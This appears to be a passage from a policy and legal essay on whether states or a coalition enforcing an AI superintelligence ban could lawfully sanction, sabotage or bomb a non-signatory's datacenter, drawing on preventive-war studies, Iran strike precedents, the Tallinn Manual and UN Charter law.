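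*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* rates the probability of war as low in absolute terms. It also concludes that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one. Both findings also appear in an earlier version of the study, which had a different title. A state that already has AGI may expect to win more easily and with fewer losses.

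This is somewhat discouraging for an AI ban, because a coalition that had given up ASI would be attacking to prevent a monopoly, which is the less likely kind of war. But the coalition would also fear extinction, which could lead its leaders to accept more risk than a fear of losing power would.

Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarises the study's answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how much AI could change the world may make a preventive attack more likely, but withholding this is hard to defend. Campaigners for a ban face the same dilemma. They need leaders to fear ASI enough to stop building it, but a nuclear-armed government that shares this fear may bomb another country without waiting for a treaty.

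*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Robert Johnson's studies went through those procedures and took more than a year. A government that believed it had only weeks to act might order an attack without commissioning the kind of study that would have changed its mind.

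According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary republished in Argentina, uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, expects the uncertain period before AGI to be the most dangerous, because governments may misjudge each other's progress. The CIA badly misjudged even large factories, at Baotou and Lanzhou.

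### Jacob Stokes on stopping China

Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers a Chinese AGI breakthrough in *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists. He doubts that having it would automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, which might not always work. He also thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI companies the way it guides Silicon Valley.

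Stokes recommends that the United States keep its technology from helping Chinese AI, open diplomatic channels on the subject and track how close each country is to AGI. He also wants officials to hold an exercise on how they could block a Chinese AGI project and at what point they might act. If China builds AGI first, he wants the United States to be ready to copy or steal the technology.

The most contentious passages concern sabotage and bombing. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as writing that a lagging state could sabotage the leading state's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Missiles and bombs would be the last option, and the most dangerous and most likely to escalate.

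TechRadar unfairly treats Stokes's paper as a proposal to bomb China. The paper ranks bombing as the most dangerous choice and calls for an exercise. TechRadar also claims that Stokes considers AGI inevitable, though he explicitly avoids saying so. But it reasonably asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would be equally justified in bombing American datacenters. Stokes's wording allows for China being justified, since "the leading state" could be either country, and many Americans expect it to be the United States.

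His hope about cyberattacks is plausible but uncertain. Iran didn't retaliate at once for Stuxnet, partly because it didn't know for a long time that it had been attacked. China would be looking for sabotage and might react more strongly if it thought its future depended on the project. His doubts about automatic dominance also weaken the case for force, because they suggest there would be time for other responses.

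### Riding out a rival's lead

In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller proposed "AGI Rideout," a strategy in which the United States prepares to survive a rival's breakthrough. They think much of the danger comes from the belief that whoever gets AGI first will stay ahead for good, because that belief drives an all-out race. Their strategy is not meant to win the race or to slow it. Drawing on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against attack and learn to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

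A government that expects to keep working armed forces and a working economy while a rival leads in AI doesn't have to bomb a datacenter on a doubtful report that the rival is about to pull ahead. President Johnson could take a similar view of China's first bomb, since the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had almost none.

A coalition could use part of this strategy by protecting its members' power grids, hospitals and nuclear command systems while sanctions took effect, which would reduce the pressure to strike early. But like Mazarr's plan, this defence won't satisfy members who fear extinction. A ban would also limit the AI that members could use to defend themselves, while the non-signatory kept improving its models.

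In the RAND collection, Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack on an AGI project into three kinds: making the attack likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and offering reassurance or rewards. A non-signatory facing a coalition could do all three by burying its datacenter, putting its missiles on alert and inviting inspectors to see part of the site. The coalition should try to make inspections the most attractive option, for example by promising trade in return and promising not to use them to pick targets.

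### One escalation, step by step

Suppose a non-signatory has 60 nuclear warheads and missiles that can reach several coalition members. It has started building a datacenter for 50,000 H100-equivalents and plans to switch it on in 18 months. The coalition includes the United States and China. The numbers and the replies below are invented, but the replies resemble what governments have done before.

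| Months | Coalition's step | Likely reply | How both could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Ends chip sales and offers monitored chips to a state that accepts inspection | Condemns the offer, buys smuggled chips and builds faster | Inspectors count the chips and sales resume |
| 6–10 | Freezes its foreign reserves and cuts off its banks | Seizes foreign companies' property and steals cryptocurrency | The coalition releases the reserves in stages as chips leave the site |
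| 10–14 | Secretly uses malware to damage the cooling | Isolates the site and hacks a power company in a member state | Both sides stop without admitting anything |
| 14–15 | Publicly gives it 30 days to admit inspectors | Puts its nuclear forces on alert and moves a hospital's records into the building | A neutral country's inspectors enter and both forces stand down |
| 15 | Fires conventional missiles at the chillers and substation, and says by hotline that it has no other target | Fires conventional missiles at the base that launched the attack | Both announce that they have finished, and the site stays shut under inspection |
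| 16 onwards | Strikes again when engineers repair the site | Hits more bases or a city, or uses a nuclear weapon | Neither side has an obvious place to stop |

The coalition must start early to have time for all these steps. Once the site is running, 50,000 chips can pass 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. If spies discover the building in month 12, the coalition has to skip most of the steps in the table or accept that the first illegal run will happen.

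The early steps are easy to reverse because neither government has to admit defeat. A ministry can describe an inspection as a trade deal, and saboteurs can simply stop. After the public deadline, a leader who backs down has to do it publicly. The coalition therefore shouldn't set a deadline unless it is willing to attack. An empty ultimatum would also make its later threats less believable, including those against weaker states.

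The most dangerous moment is when the missiles are in the air, because radar can't tell whether a cruise missile carries a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Bombers sent in first to destroy air defences may also disable radars that protect the target's nuclear forces. In 1964 Robert Johnson warned that Beijing or Moscow could mistake a limited attack on sites deep inside China for the start of a full-scale war. A hotline message helps only if the other side believes it, and a government under attack has reason to suspect a trick.

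Repeating the strike makes the gamble much worse. If each exchange carries a 5% chance of nuclear use and the coalition has to strike once a year for ten years, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.95^10 = about 40%.

A cautious coalition would probably stop after the sabotage and keep up the sanctions, hoping that delay and a better offer would change the government's mind. The non-signatory can predict this, so it would treat a threat to destroy its datacenter as a bluff, and would finish the datacenter if it could withstand the sanctions and sabotage.

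### A weaker target, or one with a nuclear protector

A small state without nuclear weapons is easier to threaten, because a strike on it would carry little risk of a catastrophic war. If the coalition controlled the chip factories and the main banks, the first two steps would also hurt it quickly. Finding the site would be the harder problem. The state might still be able to retaliate with artillery near a foreign capital, drones in range of a neighbour's datacenters, or hackers abroad. In 1994 North Korea was poor and had almost no allies, but its artillery could hit Seoul.

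A weak state also has more reason to doubt that complying will protect it, because it can't punish a coalition that breaks its word. A large power that the state trusts, perhaps one that opposed the threat of force, might have to guarantee the deal.

If a small state has a nuclear-armed ally in the coalition, pressure from that ally can often achieve more than bombing could. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up work that could have led to nuclear weapons, and both depended too heavily on American protection to refuse outright. Taiwan later resumed some of the work in secret, and the United States, again without attacking, made it shut down its main research reactor in 1988 after a senior scientist defected.

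If the ally is outside the coalition, an attack on the small state might bring the ally into the war. The ally could make this more likely by stationing its own troops or engineers at the datacenter, so that a raid would kill its citizens. Before attacking, the coalition would have to persuade the ally to stay out, as Kennedy tried to persuade Khrushchev. The coalition could offer it a share in running the ban or a concession in another dispute, but the ally might decide that a dependent state with powerful AI was worth more than either.

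## Whether international law permits action against a non-signatory

Suppose a state that never joined the ban, and has attacked no one, builds a datacenter for 50,000 H100-equivalents on its own soil. The chips could pass the MIRI agreement's limit after about 14 hours of running. International law generally allows the coalition to refuse to sell this state anything, but almost certainly forbids bombing the datacenter without permission from the UN Security Council. The legality of using malware against the datacenter falls somewhere between the two.

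### What a treaty can do to a state that never signed it

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reserves for members, in its first article, the right to own or operate AI chips that could lead to artificial superintelligence. Under that rule, members can keep chips from an outside state by refusing to sell them, but they cannot make it unlawful for that state to own some.

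Great powers rely on the same rule. When other governments adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, the United States, Britain and France said that it changed none of their legal obligations.

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's duties under the Charter prevail over conflicting duties under any other treaty. So if Article XII of the MIRI agreement permits a strike that the Charter forbids, the strike is still unlawful, however many governments signed the agreement.

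Article XII could provide a stronger legal basis for force against the coalition's own members than against non-signatories, because a state can consent to foreign force on its territory. The members of the African Union, for example, have agreed that the union may intervene in a member state to stop genocide. Lawyers disagree about whether consent given years in advance is enough without Security Council authorization, and whether a government can withdraw it once an attack has been launched.

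The law is less clear when a state has left the ban. Withdrawal normally ends a state's obligations, but the Vienna Convention allows a treaty to provide otherwise, and both drafts keep former members subject to attack. The coalition could cite those terms to justify attacking a former member, though the argument might be weak. It could not cite them against the state in the example, which never signed.

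A ban could eventually bind states that have not signed it if it became customary law, meaning a general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. Customary law usually takes years to form, and a state that has objected from the start is normally exempt.

The book also suggests that members might treat deliberately developing ASI as a crime against humanity. That wouldn't help much here, because the International Criminal Court generally can't try citizens of a state that hasn't joined the court for what they did in their own country, unless the Security Council refers the case.

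### Refusing to trade

Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act *retorsion*. Ending chip sales is an example, because no general rule obliges one country to trade with another. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, took this view in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), when it held that the American trade embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervening in other states' affairs.

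But the court also found that the embargo broke a commercial treaty between the two countries. A coalition would have to check what its members had already promised the non-signatory. If the state belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), a ban on exports to it would normally break WTO rules, and the coalition would have to rely on an exception for security emergencies. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that governments can't simply declare such an emergency for themselves. The coalition might still persuade a panel that a race to build ASI qualifies.

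Governments have run embargoes of this kind for decades without needing the buyer's consent. Scher and colleagues cite the Cold War committee through which Western countries withheld military technology, including semiconductors, from the communist bloc. They also cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports.

A *countermeasure* is a normally unlawful act, such as breaking a treaty, that a state may take to make another state stop violating international law. The violation must come first, and the response must be proportionate and must not involve force. The state in the example owes the coalition nothing under the ban, so building the datacenter is not a violation and the coalition cannot take countermeasures against it.

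This matters most for harsher sanctions, such as freezing the central bank's reserves. Some lawyers think a freeze violates international law's protection of foreign state property, in which case the coalition would have to justify it as a countermeasure. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, but Russia had just invaded Ukraine. Even then, lawyers disagreed about whether countries that Russia had not attacked could take countermeasures on Ukraine's behalf.

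The coalition's best reply would be that the non-signatory has breached a legal duty that doesn't depend on the ban. Customary law already obliges states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory don't cause serious harm abroad. The ICJ confirmed in July 2025 that this kind of duty covers greenhouse gas emissions and binds even countries outside the climate treaties. A government that let a company risk human extinction would breach such a duty if the risk were real.

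The non-signatory would deny that it was breaching international law. In the climate case, the judges could rely on decades of broadly agreed science, whereas estimates of the danger from AI vary enormously. If the coalition won the argument, it could lawfully freeze the non-signatory's reserves, but bombing would still be unlawful.

### Malware and the rule on sovereignty

The *Tallinn Manual*, which independent experts wrote at a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, is the best-known guide to the law on hacking, but it does not bind governments. The manual treats sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, as a rule that a foreign cyber operation can break.

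Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace. According to Lawfare, Britain doesn't accept that it has become one and relies instead on a broad version of the rule against intervention. This leaves Britain more room for its own intelligence and cyber operations. Japan also relies on some legal leeway for its new policy of entering and neutralising foreign computers that threaten it.

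The rule against intervention forbids one state from coercing another on matters the other may decide for itself. A government that has never promised not to train AI models may decide for itself whether to train them. If the coalition announced that it would keep ruining the government's training runs until it joined the ban, the coalition would probably be breaking this rule. Secret malware is harder to classify, since a government can't give in to pressure it doesn't know about. Some lawyers would still call it coercion because it deprives the government of the choice.

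A cyber operation may also count as force. The *Tallinn Manual* compares its "scale and effects" with those of an ordinary attack. If malware breaks machinery as a bomb would, it is probably a use of force.

The first edition of the Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, applies this test to Stuxnet. It records agreement among its experts that Stuxnet was a use of force, because it destroyed centrifuges, but disagreement over whether it was also an "armed attack", the more serious category that gives the victim a right to fight back in self-defence. Some experts thought it was, unless the attackers could themselves claim to be acting in self-defence.

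Malware that shut off the cooling and burned out thousands of chips would closely resemble Stuxnet. The legal position is less clear if malware only corrupted a training run, since the owner would lose months of work but no hardware would break. Stealing the project's plans would usually count as espionage, which international law doesn't generally forbid.

The distinction between force and armed attack could matter a great deal to the coalition, because if its malware amounted to an armed attack, the non-signatory could lawfully respond with missiles, provided its response was necessary and proportionate. The US government has long held that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence. On that view, US malware that destroyed the chips could entitle the non-signatory to respond with force.

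### A strike on a state that has attacked no one

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The Charter makes two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

The state in the example hasn't attacked anyone, so the coalition would have to argue that self-defence can begin before an attack. Most such arguments go back to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada in 1837. British forces crossed into the United States and burned it. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

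Some lawyers think Article 51 replaced this older rule and that a state must wait for the attack to begin. Others accept self-defence against an imminent attack. The ICJ didn't settle the question in the Nicaragua case, but it held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks and that sending weapons to rebels isn't one of them. Building a datacenter is further from an armed attack than arming rebels who are already fighting, so it can hardly count as one.

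Another passage in the judgment is even less helpful to the coalition. The United States had complained that Nicaragua was building up its army, and the court answered that the only rules limiting a sovereign state's weapons are those the state has accepted.

The dispute over imminence is mainly about how close an attack must be before a state may act. On the strict view, the attack must be about to happen. On a looser view, a state may act in its last window of opportunity to prevent an attack, even if the attack is some way off. The looser view would suit a coalition that had found the datacenter just before training began, since a strike achieves much less once the finished weights have been copied elsewhere. But lawyers who accept this view generally still want evidence that the other state has decided to attack, and a government that wants ASI for economic growth has made no such decision.

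Self-defence is also a weaker justification for acting against the danger that most worries advocates of a ban, which is that a state will lose control of its ASI. If the state plans to conquer its neighbours with the system, the coalition can at least argue that an armed attack is coming. But losing control of it would legally be an accident, even if it killed billions of people, just as a state does not commit an armed attack when its reactor melts down and contaminates the country next door.

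*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tries to close this gap by declaring in its Article XII that the scale and speed of the threat may make "pre-emptive actions" necessary. Members can adopt that reading of Article 51 among themselves but can't impose it on a state that didn't sign.

The coalition might also break the law by threatening to bomb the datacenter, even if it never did. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ reasoned that a threat of force is unlawful if the force itself would be. This rule has rarely deterred states, and American presidents said for two decades that force against Iran was an option. But under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state joined it because of an unlawful threat of force. If the non-signatory signed the ban to avoid an air raid, its next government could argue that the signature was invalid. Ordinary economic pressure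 doesn't have this effect, which is another reason to begin by restricting chip sales.

### How governments and lawyers judged earlier raids

Customary law depends partly on what states accept as lawful, so governments' reactions to attacks on nuclear sites matter. Those reactions have become milder since 1981.

| Attack | The attackers' justification | Governments' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Self-defence against a future nuclear attack | The Security Council condemned Israel unanimously |
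| Al-Kibar, 2007 | None at the time | Few governments commented, and the Security Council took no action |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel called its attack pre-emptive, and the United States said it was helping to defend Israel | The G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while Russia and China condemned the attacks |
| Iran, February 2026 | Israel said an earlier conflict had never ended, and American officials gave several reasons | Canada and Australia expressed support, while Russia, China and Spain opposed the attack |

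Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a poor legal precedent for bombing illegal datacenters, though people who favour doing so sometimes cite it. In Resolution 487, the UN Security Council called the raid a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and a non-signatory would claim a similar right to develop AI.

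The resolution imposed no sanctions, however, and the American ambassador explained that the United States considered the raid unlawful only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. A coalition that had spent a year offering inspections and monitored chips could meet that objection, but few other governments objected on such narrow grounds.

Other governments' silence after Israel bombed Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007 is weak evidence that they thought the raid was legal. Israel offered no legal argument at the time, so they had none to accept or reject. Some probably disliked Syria, and others were glad that the reactor was gone, and either could explain their silence.

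*The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), published in Just Security, a law journal based at New York University, reports that most international lawyers thought the February 2026 attack on Iran unlawful, because neither Israel nor the United States faced an actual or imminent armed attack. Many Western governments supported its aims anyway. Belgium's foreign minister said that the operation didn't comply with the norms but that one also had to consider reality. Germany's chancellor said that classifying the events under international law would have little effect.

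Neither man claimed that the attack was lawful. When governments call an attack illegal but understandable, they don't create a new right to carry one out, but they do reduce the consequences of breaking the existing rule.

The lawyers were slightly more divided over the June 2025 attacks. Michael Schmitt, who led the work on the *Tallinn Manual*, was open to treating Israel's first attack as lawful anticipatory self-defence. He and two colleagues saw no similar justification for the 2026 attack. The Just Security article argued that the 2025 attack failed the test of imminence but defended it as part of a war that Iran was already fighting through armed groups it supported. It found Israel's case harder to make in 2026, because there had been ceasefires and the earlier bombing had set back Iran's nuclear programme.

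The United States struggled to settle on a reason. Its ambassador to the UN cited 47 years of Iranian hostility and support for terrorism. Trump said Iran was going to attack first, but the formal report to Congress did not mention an imminent attack.

More than 100 specialists in the United States later signed a letter that calls the February attack a clear violation of the Charter (published with Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn*, 2026). The signers included former government legal advisers and military lawyers. Because signing was voluntary, the letter doesn't show what share of the profession agrees, but it fits the consensus that the other article describes.

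The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the aim of replacing Iran's government was a second violation, in addition to the attack itself. A coalition that obeyed Article XII would at least avoid this second violation, because the article rules out regime change.

Attacking the state in the example would be much harder to justify than attacking Iran. That state has no armed groups abroad and no record of attacks, and it has broken no treaty. If most lawyers rejected the case for attacking Iran in 2026, they would presumably reject this one.

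### The plea of necessity

Necessity looks more promising than self-defence because it doesn't require an attack, or even any wrongdoing by the other state. It excuses a state for breaking a rule when that was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The usual example is the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast.

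The ICJ has interpreted "imminent" broadly in this context. In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, it said that a distant danger could be imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. Advocates who think ASI would kill everyone by default could cite that statement. But Hungary lost the case, partly because the dangers it feared from the dam were too uncertain. Even a 10% chance of extinction would fall short of the court's standard, because extinction would be neither certain nor inevitable.

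The coalition would also have to show that bombing was the only way to avert the danger, which is difficult if it hasn't tried sanctions. And the bombing must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. A government that has spent billions on its AI industry will say that the industry is such an interest and that the bombing seriously damaged it.

The main obstacle is that necessity can't excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafted the standard text on when states are responsible for unlawful acts, lists the ban on aggression among these rules. Firing a missile at a datacenter on another state's territory is plainly force against that state, whereas bombing the tanker involved no force against another country because it was an abandoned wreck.

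Some scholars think the absolute rule against the use of force covers only large acts of aggression, so a state could still plead necessity for a small raid. The International Law Commission's commentary suggests otherwise, because it leaves the question of when force is lawful to the UN Charter. Most lawyers therefore conclude that necessity can't justify a strike on a datacenter.

It might excuse something milder, such as freezing money or disrupting a training run without breaking anything. The coalition might then have to pay for what it destroyed. In the example, 50,000 chips at $30,000 each come to $1.5 billion, which a group of rich countries could easily afford. Paying compensation would also make the coalition look much less like a rival trying to ruin the owner.

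### Permission from the Security Council

Unlike the coalition, the UN Security Council can lawfully impose sanctions or authorise force once it determines, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, that a situation threatens international peace. Every UN member must comply with the Council's binding decisions, even if it hasn't accepted the ban.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The MIRI agreement begins with the United States and China, which would remove two possible vetoes, but Britain, France or Russia could still block a resolution. If one of the five built the datacenter, it could veto any resolution against itself, and a small state protected by a permanent member would be nearly as safe.

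The Security Council has twice imposed obligations on states that had not joined the relevant treaty, in ways a coalition could copy. In one case, Resolution 1540 of 2004 ordered every state to stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of the materials. It bound India, Israel and Pakistan, although none of them had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI version could order every government to stop companies from training models above a certain size. But Resolution 1540 did not restrict governments' own weapons programmes, so a close copy would not cover the datacenter in the example if the state owned it.

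Resolution 1718 was aimed at a single state, North Korea. The Council adopted it in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the resolution ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons and return to the treaty. The Council also imposed sanctions, using the part of Chapter VII that excludes force, but North Korea did not comply.

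Five days is fast for diplomacy but too slow here, because the chips in the example need only 14 hours. The Council would therefore have to set a limit for every country in a standing resolution before anyone built the datacenter. Exceeding the limit would then be a breach of international law, which could justify countermeasures. The resolution would still not permit a strike unless its text authorized one.

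Governments would probably fight hardest over that last point. In 1990 the Security Council authorised "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The United States and Britain claimed that this permission had revived when they bombed Iraq in 1998 and invaded it in 2003, but many other governments disagreed. The notes to the MIRI agreement cite the pressure on Iraq as a precedent. But that pressure began with the Council's permission, and it was most controversial when the attackers acted without fresh permission. After that experience, Russia and China would be reluctant to approve any general authority to bomb datacenters.

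When the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, critics objected that fifteen governments shouldn't make laws for everyone else. This objection applies more strongly to the MIRI agreement's two-member council, which has no authority over states outside the agreement.

### Whether the building would be a lawful target

The laws of war would apply to the coalition's strike whether or not the Security Council had authorised it, because they bind both the aggressor and the victim. An attack can therefore break these laws even in a lawful war, or comply with them in an unlawful one.

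The laws of war divide all objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The definition does not include how dangerous an object is to humanity. As Just Security points out in an article on civilian infrastructure, calling an object "critical" or "essential" has no legal effect, and the same is presumably true of "dangerous".

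The Amazon strikes led several lawyers to apply the definition to datacenters. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* concludes that a site qualifies if armed forces use it to process intelligence, plan operations or run military AI. A contract between its owner and an army isn't enough if the site itself doesn't serve the armed forces. Planned future use can also count, but past use can't, so a datacenter that trained a military model last year and has no further role is not a lawful target. If the finished weights had already gone elsewhere, the coalition might have no legal grounds to hit the building, and would have little practical reason to.

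In the example, whether the datacenter is a lawful target depends largely on what the model is for. If the state's generals plan to use the model to design weapons, the datacenter is probably a military objective. If a company is training it to discover drugs and write software, the site is probably civilian, even if the coalition is right that the model could kill everyone. A government that boasts about ruling the world with ASI makes a strike easier to justify legally, so a careful government would emphasize medical uses instead.

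The attacker must also presume that a site is civilian when in doubt. Under the MIRI agreement, members are to presume the opposite, that any unauthorised training above the limit is aimed at ASI. They can apply that rule among themselves, but it doesn't establish whether a datacenter serves an army. Scher and colleagues mention that another agreement might treat AI datacenters as military facilities. Members could accept that label for their own sites, but it would not change the status of a datacenter in a country that hadn't signed.

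Iran seems to have failed this part of the test. An attacker has to know beforehand what a target does for the enemy, but Iranian state media said the strikes on the Amazon sites were meant to find that out. *Bombing Clouds* (2026), from the technology and peace foundation ICT4Peace, likewise finds that the public record does not show the strikes were lawful. The Just Security analysis says they were unlawful if no armed force used the sites or was almost certain to, but outsiders have not been able to establish whether that was the case.

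Many datacenters serve both soldiers and civilians. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), accepts that such a site may be a legitimate target. But most datacenters do no military work, so The Intercept (2026) is too sweeping when it suggests that server farms may now have the same status as bomb factories.

The attacker then has to consider whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If so, it may not attack. Lawyers disagree about what counts as civilian harm when a site has both military and civilian uses. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so they don't count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, says this damage should count.

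If the non-signatory kept hospital records beside its AI chips, the coalition could ignore the destroyed servers on the American view. On either view, it would have to count patients who could foreseeably die because doctors had lost the records, but not people who merely couldn't use a banking app.

Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, take the stricter view that the laws of war generally prohibit attacks on datacenters. They argue that a bomb can't destroy only the military data when it is mixed with civilian data on the same machines. They call Iran's strikes likely war crimes, and say the American and Israeli bombing of at least two datacenters in Tehran on 5 March risked being unlawful for the same reasons. The *Tallinn Manual* reaches a similar conclusion about a cyberattack that damages a mostly civilian datacenter when a more precise method is available.

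Their general conclusion seems too strong for a site whose AI chips only train a military model. It is more convincing for an ordinary cloud site, where an attacker can rarely know whose data it would destroy.

The proportionality rule also limits how the coalition can use its best argument, that it is saving eight billion lives. Attackers must weigh civilian deaths against a *military* advantage. It is far from obvious that preventing an accident with ASI counts as one, even if the coalition's leaders believe that so many lives are at stake that almost any number of dead technicians is acceptable. Article XII leaves attackers wide discretion over how far to spare civilians, but they must call off the mission if civilian deaths would exceed the legal limit.

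The state must also take feasible steps to keep civilians away from military targets, for instance by storing hospital records in a different building from its AI chips. Even if the state deliberately broke this duty, the coalition would still be bound by its own. Members of the ban would find separation easier, because the MIRI agreement already calls for keeping AI chips apart from other computers. That rule is meant to help inspections, but it would also mean fewer hospital systems in buildings that might be attacked.

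A project that Schmitt is co-leading on how international law applies to AI in military operations may clarify some of these questions. NUS Centre for International Law's *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026) describes the project. A manual of this kind can't bind governments, though it can persuade them.

### Illegal but legitimate

If the law forbids the strike, the coalition could admit that and strike anyway. An independent commission took roughly this position on NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, which it called illegal but legitimate. The Security Council had not authorised the bombing, but NATO said it was protecting civilians in Kosovo. Just Security's article on Iran attributes the mild reactions to the 2026 war to the same reasoning.

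The argument is attractive when the alternative might be extinction. The drafters of the UN Charter had armies crossing borders in mind, and nobody in 1945 was worried that a company might destroy the world by mistake. If a government knew for certain that a datacenter would kill everyone next week, few people would want it to wait for a Security Council vote.

An older doctrine goes further. In the nineteenth century, many lawyers held that a state's right of self-preservation could override its other obligations. Most lawyers think the Charter ended that right. But in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in self-defence when its survival was at stake. The Just Security article suggests that the old right may have survived unacknowledged, and that Israel's fear of Iran may have helped revive it.

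They don't welcome this, because any state can claim that its survival is in danger. They object to "illegal but legitimate" for a similar reason, since leaders may disagree about whether an action is a moral duty or a wrong, whereas international law is meant to give states a common language that reflects practical agreements about morality and shared interests. They would rather have international institutions deal with threats before any government feels it has to act alone.

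Both objections are strong in the case of AI, where governments disagree about whether the danger exists at all. The non-signatory could also invoke self-preservation, saying that it needs ASI to survive among hostile neighbours, or that it has to strike first at a coalition that has threatened to bomb it.

A coalition that attacks a non-signatory may not receive the sympathy that Iran's attackers did, either. The Just Security article attributes much of that sympathy to the Iranian government's own conduct, including the killing of thousands of protesters in January 2026. A non-signatory could be a peaceful democracy that treats its citizens well and thinks the coalition is wrong about AI.

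Advocates of a ban can answer the objection that a non-signatory never consented by pointing to ordinary law. Nobody signs a tax code before it applies to them, and most people don't think this makes taxation a crime. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* starts from the remark that people pay their taxes because the government would otherwise eventually send someone with a gun, though he still sees an important difference between two kinds of violence.

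The comparison with taxpayers works better for the Security Council than for the coalition. Taxpayers live under a legislature with recognised authority over them, and they can appeal to a court that the tax office doesn't control. Nearly every state has accepted the Council's authority by joining the UN. The coalition would make the rule, judge the violation and send the bombers itself. It could reduce this difference by publishing its evidence, seeking a Council vote first and letting an outside court decide afterwards whether it owed compensation. The MIRI agreement's own review, by the United States and China, would not be a substitute for that court.

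The "illegal but legitimate" argument also does not depend on a ban. If fear of extinction can justify bombing a datacenter in a country that has not signed one, any government with that fear could use the same argument today against the largest AI datacenters, most of which are in the United States.
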